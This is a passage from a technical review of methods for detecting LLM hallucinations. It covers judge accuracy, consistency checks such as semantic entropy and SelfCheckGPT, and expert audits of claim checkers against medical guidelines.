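The sub-checks also affected the judge's accuracy, raising it on four criteria and lowering it on two. With GPT-4.1-mini and about 476 human-labelled cases for each criterion, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether claims about a candidate were accurate and from 79.2% to 89.2% on whether the listed skills were relevant. It rose by only 2.5 and 0.2 points on two criteria where the judge already did well. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on job details and from 100% to 91.4% on logical plausibility. The paper's summary gives the range of gains but omits these two losses.

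Qi and colleagues attribute these losses to old labels that were more lenient than the new checks, and report that a review confirmed 67 outdated labels. The two drops total roughly 105 cases, so outdated labels can explain at most about two-thirds of them.

The experiments on confidence estimates used three public benchmarks. The judge decides whether a summary is consistent with a news article in SummEval, whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim in FEVER, and whether a biomedical abstract supports a claim in SciFact. The figures are AUROCs, which measure how well the confidence estimates separate the judge's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

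| Judge and method | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VERDI | 0.681 | 0.699 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B, VERDI | 0.637 | 0.560 | not tested |

The token probabilities of GPT-4.1-mini were useless because at least 99.4% of them were above 0.999, probably because the judge wrote its analysis first. Once the judge has written that a claim is fabricated, "no" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the analysis is right. P(True) would presumably have the same problem if the model wrote an analysis before the program read the probability.

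VERDI's own signals contribute less than they appear to in the table. On FEVER, the number of negations alone had an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737. On the company's data, the four simple counts alone scored 0.843, and adding the three signals lowered this to 0.832. The weights often don't work on other subjects. A regression trained on the company's data scored 0.517 on SummEval, so users will probably need marked verdicts of their own.

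VERDI failed on one of the company's criteria, whether a text promises too much. Its AUROC there was 0.459, worse than guessing, while verbalised confidence reached 0.735. Exaggeration is a matter of tone, and the judge has no list of claims to match against a document. But neither AUROC is precise, because the judge was right 96% of the time on this criterion, which leaves only about 19 errors to detect. Some of the best results are imprecise for the same reason, such as VERDI's AUROC of 0.902 for GPT-5.4-mini on whether a text makes any claims about the candidate, which is based on about two errors.

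Qi and colleagues report what happens when a person reviews GPT-5.4-mini's least certain verdicts on three criteria with more errors. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Criterion | Judge's accuracy | Verdicts flagged | Errors caught | Flagged verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the candidate | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 69% |
| Job details | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 62% |
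| Relevance of skills | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 42% |

This is much more useful than Twin-Pass's tiers. Reviewing about a fifth of the verdicts catches most of the errors, with little time wasted on correct ones. The results may slightly overstate the performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms, apparently using the same verdicts.

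The remaining errors often have coherent reasoning behind them. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had a step-verdict alignment of 0.8 or more. The judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading, so there was no contradiction for VERDI to detect.

### Grading against itemised criteria

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often model judges are right, using 2,458 criteria that a piece of work either meets or doesn't. About two-thirds of the criteria concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern full records of AI agents working on software, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every criterion separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest.

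One experiment scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy because the software agents met 83% of their criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would have had an ordinary accuracy of 83%.

| Judge | Research reports | Software work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
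| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models match the human annotators on reports and come close on software. The human figures may be slightly too high, since the final labels came partly from the same annotators. If a judge with 94.7% balanced accuracy has the same error rate in both directions, its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 18, compared with about 1.2 for a top rating from Twin-Pass.

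Most of this gap probably comes from a difference in the tasks. These judges check whether a report contains something or whether an agent did something, and the evidence is in the text they read, while a Twin-Pass grader has to know telecommunications. A model could correctly confirm that a report states a heating value for coke, to one decimal place and in the right units, without noticing that the value is wrong. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that were too vague to label reliably.

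Even a judge with 94.7% accuracy would get at least one of ten criteria wrong in about 42% of reports if its errors were independent. Peng and colleagues found that two common errors were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and rejecting work for lacking something the criterion didn't require.

The three strongest judges made these mistakes in mostly different places. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for reports and 20.6% for software, which the researchers call surprisingly low. But if overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either made, independent judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% for reports and 7% for software. Adding a second judge from another developer should therefore help, but by less than its accuracy alone suggests.

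Asking the same judge again helped, but most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Combining criteria in one call to save money made little difference to accuracy on reports, but on software every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. VERDI's sub-checks also share a single call, but its documents are much shorter than these agent records.

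Prompt wording mattered most for the weaker judges. On a sample of the software criteria, an instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points. The same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points, so a prompt that improves one judge may not suit another.

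## Experiments that compare repeated answers

A program that compares repeated answers only measures how much they vary, so it doesn't need the knowledge a grader needs to recognise a wrong answer.

A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model has learned a fact well, nearly all the probability lies on answers that state it, so repeated answers agree. If it hasn't, the probability spreads across several plausible answers, and the repeated answers contradict each other. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this behaviour to training that rewards answering fluently more than admitting ignorance.

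Agreement between repeated answers is an imperfect test of correctness. Answers to an ambiguous question can differ without any being wrong, and a model that has firmly learned a false claim will keep repeating it. Repeated errors are the more serious problem for anyone who wants to use an answer without further review, and most later methods are meant to solve it.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that needs only the model's text. It gives the model the same prompt several more times and scores each sentence of the original answer by how well the new answers support it. The experiments used 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote, mostly about individual people. SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences and passages better than the methods it was compared with, including some that used token probabilities.

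The most accurate version used a language model to make the comparisons, which takes a lot of computation. Checking a ten-sentence passage against 20 new answers requires 200 comparisons. Scoring whole sentences also hides some errors, because one sentence can contain both a true and a false statement. Newer methods include comparisons that need less computation. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, checks whether the answer's words, or close synonyms, are common in the other answers.

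### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which gives one number for the whole set of answers. The program works in three steps.

1. It samples several answers to the same question.
2. It puts two answers in the same group, or *cluster*, if each entails the other. "24.8" and "about 24.8 million Btu" would share a cluster. "Coke contains ash" and "coke is 10% ash" would not, because the second entails the first but the first doesn't entail the second.
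3. It calculates the entropy of the clusters.

The formula is

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the probability of the first cluster, and so on. The 2023 method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster. Without access to those probabilities, a program can use the share of answers that fall in each cluster.

If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, their entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. Ten answers that agree have an entropy of 0, even if all ten are wrong, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

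Semantic entropy also describes the question, not the particular answer the user received. The 7, 2 and 1 split gives 0.80 whether the primary answer is in the majority or is the single outlier. To estimate whether one answer is correct, a user therefore also needs to know how many of the repeats agree with it.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues aimed semantic entropy only at arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations. Kim and colleagues used the same word for answers that stay wrong no matter how the question is asked, so a detector that finds the first kind may miss the second.

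### BSDetector

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) combines repeated answers with a form of grading. Its method, BSDetector, asks the model for five new answers, each explained step by step. An entailment model estimates the probability that each new answer and the original don't contradict each other, and a simpler test checks whether the two are identical. The consistency score, O, is the average of these comparisons.

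BSDetector then shows the model the original answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain, which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. It asks again with the words "Are you really sure", and averages the two replies to get the self-reflection score, S. The final confidence is

confidence = β × O + (1 − β) × S

Suppose three of five new answers match the coke answer of 28.0, the model first judges it correct, and then becomes unsure. O is 0.6 and S is 0.75, so equal weights give 0.675. (The paper recommends a larger β if one trusts the model's self-reflection more, but in the formula a larger β gives self-reflection less weight.)

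The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school mathematics problems, CSQA contains commonsense questions and TriviaQA contains trivia.

| Questions | Repeated answers alone | Self-reflection alone | BSDetector | BSDetector without step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
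| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

BSDetector's combined score beat both of its parts on all four datasets. But on GSM8K, almost all the improvement over self-reflection disappeared without the step-by-step instruction. That instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 47% to 71%, so BSDetector was partly comparing one answer with five that were more likely to be correct. Current reasoning models already work through a problem before they answer, so they would probably gain less.

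### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a mistake that repeating the question does not reveal. When asked whether 3691 is a prime number, the model answered no each time and offered false divisors such as 7 and 13. The same model correctly answered yes when asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?"

SAC3 has a model write ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The answering model replies to each one, and the program checks whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. It compares pairs because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of new pairs that differ in meaning from the original.

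With GPT-3.5, rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on 500 questions about prime numbers. This result is much weaker than it looks because every number in the set was prime. Half of the answers being tested were a correct "yes" and half were an invented "no", so a model that said yes to every reworded question would have separated the correct answers from the invented ones perfectly without checking whether any number was prime. A second set, about US senators, has the same flaw, since the right answer is always no.

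The improvements on ordinary questions are smaller but more believable. Zhang and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's answers to two sets of about 250 questions by hand. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on questions from Google users. The gains for GPT-4 were about as large. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings, so the check needn't take much computation.

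Rewording the question helps only if the false belief depends on the wording. Every natural rewording of the coke question would still make it easy to treat coke as pure carbon.

### Asking a second model

There is also a theoretical reason to use more than one model. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) splits the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning into two parts. Semantic entropy is the part that remains when we take a particular model as given. The other part is uncertainty about whether that model is the right one, which is very hard to calculate for models with billions of parameters, but a second model gives a rough estimate of it.

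SAC3 can also put the original question and its rewordings to a second model. With the open model Guanaco-33B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.880 on HotpotQA. On the Google questions it was 0.727, worse than rewording the question for GPT-3.5 alone. The second model also has to know enough to answer. The two that Zhang and colleagues tried refused many of the senator questions, and checks using them detected only 21% and 46% of the wrong answers there.

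In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how much they could improve on existing ways of scoring one model's repeated answers. They trained a neural network on labeled examples to find the best way to turn comparisons between ten answers into a score. The best existing formulas, which need no such training, performed almost as well, so a better formula for the same answers would have added little. Adding ten answers from a second model raised the best achievable performance, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

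Xue and colleagues use a two-stage rule that runs a second model only for doubtful cases, because running it can take far more compute than generating the original answers.

1. The program draws ten answers from the first model and calculates their disagreement, which is 1 minus the average entailment score over all pairs. If disagreement is below a low threshold, it accepts the answer. If it is above a high threshold, it flags the answer as a hallucination.
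2. If disagreement falls between the thresholds, the program draws ten answers from the second model and calculates the disagreement between the two models. It accepts the answer if this is below a third threshold and flags it otherwise.

Suppose the low threshold is 0.2, the high one is 0.7 and the third is 0.5. If entailment is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, ten answers in clusters of 7, 2 and 1 have an average entailment of (49 + 4 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.54. Their disagreement is 0.46, which is between the low and high thresholds, so the program sends the question to the second model. If that model gives the majority answer all ten times, the disagreement between the models is 0.3 and the program accepts the answer. If it always gives the answer that appeared twice, the disagreement is 0.8 and the program flags the majority answer.

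Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Querying Llama 3 70B as the second model on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. The two-stage rule kept 95% of that gain while querying it on 72% to 86.5% of questions. Keeping 70% of the gain required querying it on only 40% to 49%. Even so, if the second model is ten times as large as the first, querying it on 72% of questions adds about 7.2 times the computation of the original check.

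The rule saves money by not consulting the second model when the first model's answers all agree. If the first model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the disagreement is 0 and the program accepts the answer, even though the second model is most useful for catching this kind of error. A user who cares more about confident mistakes than about cost should send at least some of the unanimous answers to the second model.

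*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system that combines rewording with the use of several models. It splits an answer into sentences, and a judge compares each sentence with ten answers that different models gave to differently worded prompts. Each comparison scores 0 if the sentence is supported, 1 if it is contradicted and 0.5 if the result is unclear. If any sentence's weighted average score is high enough, the system marks the whole answer as non-factual.

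Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers with human labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. FINCH-ZK scored 65.1 on whole answers, against 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT. FINCH-ZK also scored 62.0 when all the comparison answers came from one model, so using several models added about three points. Changing the judge to Llama 4 Scout raised the score to 76.3. The quality of the comparison evidently affected the score much more than the variety of the answers did.

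With ten comparison answers, detection used 36 times the resources needed to write the original answer. Using three answers and judging all the sentences together reduced this to 8 times. Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may amplify their shared biases. This is consistent with the finding that nine judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Thirteen methods on seven datasets

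In September 2026, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY published *From Tokens to Semantics*, a broader comparison that used newer models. They tested 13 methods on seven datasets with Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. They drew ten answers to most questions and used GPT-4.1 to label the hallucinations. The methods fall into five groups.

- Five use only the meanings of the answers. They are standard semantic entropy, two versions that allow for meanings the ten answers happened to miss, and two that use degrees of similarity instead of clusters. One of the last two is Von Neumann entropy.
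- TopK uses only token probabilities. It adds the average uncertainty between candidate tokens to the variation in average confidence from one answer to the next.
- Two versions of CoCoA multiply the model's uncertainty about the primary answer by that answer's average difference in meaning from the others.
- Two "gated" methods use semantic entropy when there are several clusters. When there is only one, they switch to a logistic regression on token probabilities.
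- Three "stacked" methods use a logistic regression on both kinds of evidence for every question.

The gated and stacked methods need marked answers for training. The others need them only to choose a threshold.

The table gives the AUROC with GPT-5.4 for one or more methods from each group. The cheque test used 20 answers per image.

| Dataset | Examples | Standard semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
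|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous questions | 198 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.629 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 171 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 199 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD, questions on a supplied passage | 200 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
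| Questions on long regulatory and financial documents | 30 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.435 | 0.625 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, so on four of the seven datasets it was no better than guessing. The main reason is that most hallucinated cases had all their answers in one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. (The paper gives no breakdown of these shares by model.)

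The clustering method may explain part of the figure of up to 99%, so the models may have repeated the same mistake less often than it suggests. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and put answers in the same cluster if their lists were similar enough, rather than using the entailment test from *Semantic Uncertainty*. Two summaries that differ in one figure, or two cheque amounts that differ in one digit, can easily end up in the same cluster. Von Neumann entropy is calculated from the same lists without dividing the answers into clusters, and with GPT-5.4 it scored 0.750 on the summaries and 0.774 on the cheques. GPT-5.4's answers therefore did vary in informative ways, and the clustering discarded that variation. With GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 and 0.581, so it doesn't always recover a useful signal.

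Token probabilities helped detect some of the errors for which all the repeated answers fell into a single cluster. Among single-cluster cases, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the single-cluster hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. These answers were both consistent and confident, so this kind of check has little basis for flagging them.

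AmbigQA includes questions with more than one correct answer, so repeated answers can differ and still be correct. One question asks how many members a criminal jury has, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. An engineer could have the same problem when asking for a property without stating the temperature or pressure.

No group of methods was consistently best. Across 26 usable combinations of model and dataset, a stacked method came first or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, a gated method in three and a meaning-only method in one. The best stacked method was within 0.05 of the top score in 20 combinations. This count favours the stacked methods a little, since they had three entries and TopK had one.

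Pawar and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini. On every dataset, the leader's interval overlapped that of at least one competitor, so the exact rankings are unreliable. The results of the document test are especially uncertain because it has only 30 sets of questions.

The best temperature also varied by dataset. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the average AUROC of the stacked methods from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA. A user would have to choose the temperature by testing it on marked questions from the intended subject.

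### Finance and law

The finance and law questions come from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark used for the hallucination rates given earlier, and ask for precise names, dates and amounts. Pawar and colleagues combine the two subjects into one set of 200 questions and report no separate result for either. The figures below differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from ranking all 200 questions together instead of averaging the results of five smaller groups.

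| Model | Standard semantic entropy | TopK | Better CoCoA version | Best stacked method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, first run | 0.506 | 0.735 | 0.697 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, second run | 0.522 | 0.621 | 0.633 | 0.640 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.523 | 0.767 | 0.615 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.503 | 0.725 | 0.593 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.515 | 0.584 | 0.542 | 0.579 |

Semantic entropy did about as well as guessing with every model. In one example, the right answer was December 15, 2022, and the hallucinated answer was December 15, 2021. A comparison of overall meaning would probably treat the two dates as nearly identical.

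In the first run, TopK did clearly better than semantic entropy, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.81 compared with 0.42 to 0.59. The best stacked method had an interval of 0.67 to 0.82, so training on marked answers brought no clear benefit over TopK.

The second run is a reason to be cautious about all these figures. When the same model answered the questions again, the scores of TopK and the best stacked method both fell by more than 0.10, to below the lower ends of their original intervals. Those intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation in the model's answers between runs. A bank that tested a detector on one run could easily overestimate how well it would work on the next.

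TopK also depends on which token probabilities the service returns. In the first run, its AUROC was 0.621 with only the chosen token's probability and 0.721 with the probabilities of the three most likely candidates. GPT-5.4's service returned the probability of just one candidate, so TopK measured only how much the model's average confidence varied between the ten answers, but its AUROC still reached 0.725.

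### Whether the detectors measure correctness

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that detectors of this kind measure consistency rather than correctness. They observe that two models can have the same accuracy but make very different errors. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, Llama 2 changed its answer to 61% of the questions and Llama 3 to 31%.

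On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of the correct answer, amoxicillin. A repetition check might catch the first error but would miss the second, which is arguably more dangerous because the user gets no warning.

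Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt have at least a 0.8 chance of producing the same choice. Nine matching choices out of ten would just qualify. They tested their argument on 16 open models and three benchmarks, using four detectors: two based on token probabilities, one on the similarity of internal representations and one adapted from SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they calculated each detector's average score on correct answers and on wrong ones, then tested statistically whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They repeated the procedure to compare consistent answers with inconsistent ones.

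The four detectors and three benchmarks made 12 combinations. The averages for consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly, at the 5% level, in 11 of them. The averages for correct and wrong answers differed significantly in six, none of which involved TruthfulQA, a benchmark containing popular misconceptions that models tend to repeat.

The results support the claim that these detectors track consistency more closely than correctness. They don't show that the detectors fail to track correctness altogether, since half of the tests for correctness found a difference. A significance test measures only whether the averages differ reliably, not how well a detector separates individual answers, and the paper acknowledges that the scores could be more predictive than this test shows. The experiments used models from 2021 to 2024, only multiple-choice questions, and fairly simple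 detectors.

Consistency checks can still be useful because models are often inconsistent when they are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, but there can be many of these. In the BNY study, 61% of the hallucinated cases on AmbigQA had more than one cluster. In the earlier Bayesian example, a failed check lowered the estimate from 0.80 to 0.40, while a pass raised it only to 0.90. It can therefore make sense to send an answer to a person when repeated answers disagree, even if agreement would not be a good reason to accept it.

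Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence of correctness when the model often repeats the same wrong answer. How often this happens varies by subject, and a user can find out only by grading some of the answers that the model gives consistently.

Dealing with persistent errors requires evidence from outside the model, but giving the model documents can bring back some of the inconsistency. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models passages from Wikipedia, more answers became consistently correct. But many persistent errors turned into answers that changed with the wording of the question, because the search program found different passages for different wordings.

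## Expert audits of checks made against documents

Checking an answer against a reference document can catch an error that the model repeats every time it checks itself. The document may also be newer than the model's training data, which matters for medical guidelines and engineering standards. Anyone who doubts a verdict can read the passage it was based on.

Several teams have had people review the verdicts of document-based checks one by one, and often found that a large share of the alarms were false.

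### From claims to verdicts

Most document-based checkers work in four steps.

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces words such as "it" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim. It usually converts the claim and the passages into lists of numbers representing their meaning and picks the passages with the most similar lists.
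3. A verifier reads the claim with those passages and calls it supported, contradicted or undecided.
4. A program combines the verdicts. It may flag the answer if any claim is contradicted, report the share of claims with support, or ask a model to rewrite the contradicted ones.

In the coke example, a handbook table giving an ash content of 10% would contradict the claim that coke is almost pure carbon. A passage about charcoal would leave the claim undecided. An undecided verdict may mean only that the search didn't find a relevant document, so it should barely change the estimate.

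### Where the search fails

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts assess a typical medical search system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages supported any fact that an adequate answer needed. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Overall, the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. This system searched using the question, to help a model write an answer. A checker searches for evidence about one specific claim, which should be easier to find, but that search doesn't target facts that the answer left out.

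*VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks text about a patient against the patient's own records. According to the paper, the number of retrieved facts affected performance more than anything else, and performance was apparently still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed.

The verifier then has to find the relevant lines. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,738 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators had recorded the passage they based each verdict on. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three possible verdicts. Random guessing would score 0.313.

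| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Long extract from the right page | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

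Evidence helped every model, but the Llama model lost nearly all the benefit when it had to choose among pages. The extra pages barely affected the two commercial models. The extracts always included the deciding passage, so these scores don't reflect failed searches, and a system in actual use would presumably do worse.

Including the original question and answer in the prompt also biased the verifier. The share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt contained the deciding passage. The other three open models had the same bias. Leaving the draft in a verification prompt causes a similar problem, and the remedy in both cases is to remove the earlier answer.

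All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points when they read the long extract. The gap was statistically significant for only three models, but it matters to anyone who mainly needs the answer.

### An audit of 606 alarms

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined every alarm that one checker raised. Their questions cover four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published between 2021 and 2025. One hundred describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and 60 ask for facts such as treatment thresholds. A practising internist reviewed all 160 questions.

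GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split each answer into claims and compared them with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages. The first kept most tables whole, and the second split many of them into single recommendations or rows. The third and fourth also used the smaller passages, but the third searched only the right guideline and the fourth searched only the right section of it. The researchers ran each method three times on every question, producing 1,920 checked answers.

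On its first pass, the verifier marked 606 claims as contradicted. The audit sorted them into four classes:

- 284 true hallucinations, which contradicted the guidelines;
- 235 verifier errors, where the claim agreed with the guidelines;
- 50 deviations from other sources, where another source supported the claim and the guidelines didn't directly contradict it;
- 37 version mismatches, where the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

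Only 47% of the alarms were for true hallucinations. The audit confirmed 59 distinct errors, and recall in the next table is the share of these that the checker caught.

| Retrieval setting | Alarms | True hallucinations | Precision | Recall, single run | Recall, three runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Smaller passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
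| Smaller passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Smaller passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

The last setting did best, but each row had only about 150 alarms, so chance could explain its lead in precision. It also had the advantage of information that a working system might lack, namely which section each question came from.

Agreement between settings was more informative. When all four flagged the same claim, it was a true hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

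The precision depends on what counts as an error. A doctor who wants current advice might object to the 37 claims that followed another edition, and counting them as errors would raise the precision to 53%. The internist confirmed the labels for true hallucinations, but the paper describes no such review of the 235 claims labeled as verifier errors. A second model also labeled 113 of those claims as contradicted. If the auditors were wrong about all 113, precision would be 66%, and about a third of the flags would still be false alarms.

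Labels from a single expert may be unreliable. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that experts working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of claims from AI-written research reports, although they felt confident. They did better when they could examine a verifier's verdict and reasons.

Other audits found a similar imbalance between the two kinds of verdict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from a method called VeriScore but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. George and Stuhlmüller's audit of scientific summaries found much the same.

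In an oncology study, a larger share of the flagged claims were wrong. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o to write answers with access to cancer guidelines and then check each claim against newly retrieved passages. Medical raters judged GPT-4o's verdicts on four sets of questions.

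| Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the prompts | 66% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test set | 100% | 47% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 85% | 46% |
| Neurology | 86% | 52% |

The perfect precision is based on very few flagged claims, which appeared in only seven of the 60 test answers. The abstract's "80% hallucination detection rate" is hard to reconcile with the results, where the rate is no more than 50% on any set. The 78% in the table is the rate for all false claims, on the questions the team used to develop the prompts.

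Vladika and colleagues found that changing the number of worked examples in the prompt traded missed hallucinations against false alarms. Going from no examples to four raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. They chose four because they considered a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm.

In law, *GANDR* (2026) reports a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875 for a claim checker, as judged by two annotators with legal training. The checker had already flagged about three-quarters of the sampled claims, so recall in ordinary use is probably lower. The annotators also worked from the checker's list of claims, so they couldn't notice any that it had dropped when it split the answer.

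### A second verifier

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again, along with 300 that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, using the same passages. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of the claims. Their verdicts would have matched on 47.8% by chance, given how often each one raised an alarm. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

kappa = (0.742 − 0.478) ÷ (1 − 0.478) = 0.505

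A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.505 moderate.

GPT-5.4 confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but it also labeled as contradicted 48% of the correct claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. It flagged only 11 of the 300 accepted claims, so it wasn't generally prone to false alarms, but it tended to raise them on the same correct claims as the first verifier. If a program acted only on claims that both models flagged, precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but the program would miss 50 of the 284 real hallucinations.

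The second verifier may be more useful on accepted claims. The internist reviewed 100 of these without seeing either model's verdict and found five errors. Three were among the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and two were among the other 89. A reviewer with limited time seems better off starting with the disputed claims, although 11 is a very small sample.

### How a low miss rate hides low recall

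Disputed claims made up 11% of the internist's sample but only 3.7% of the 300 accepted claims from which it came. To correct for this, the researchers weighted the two groups:

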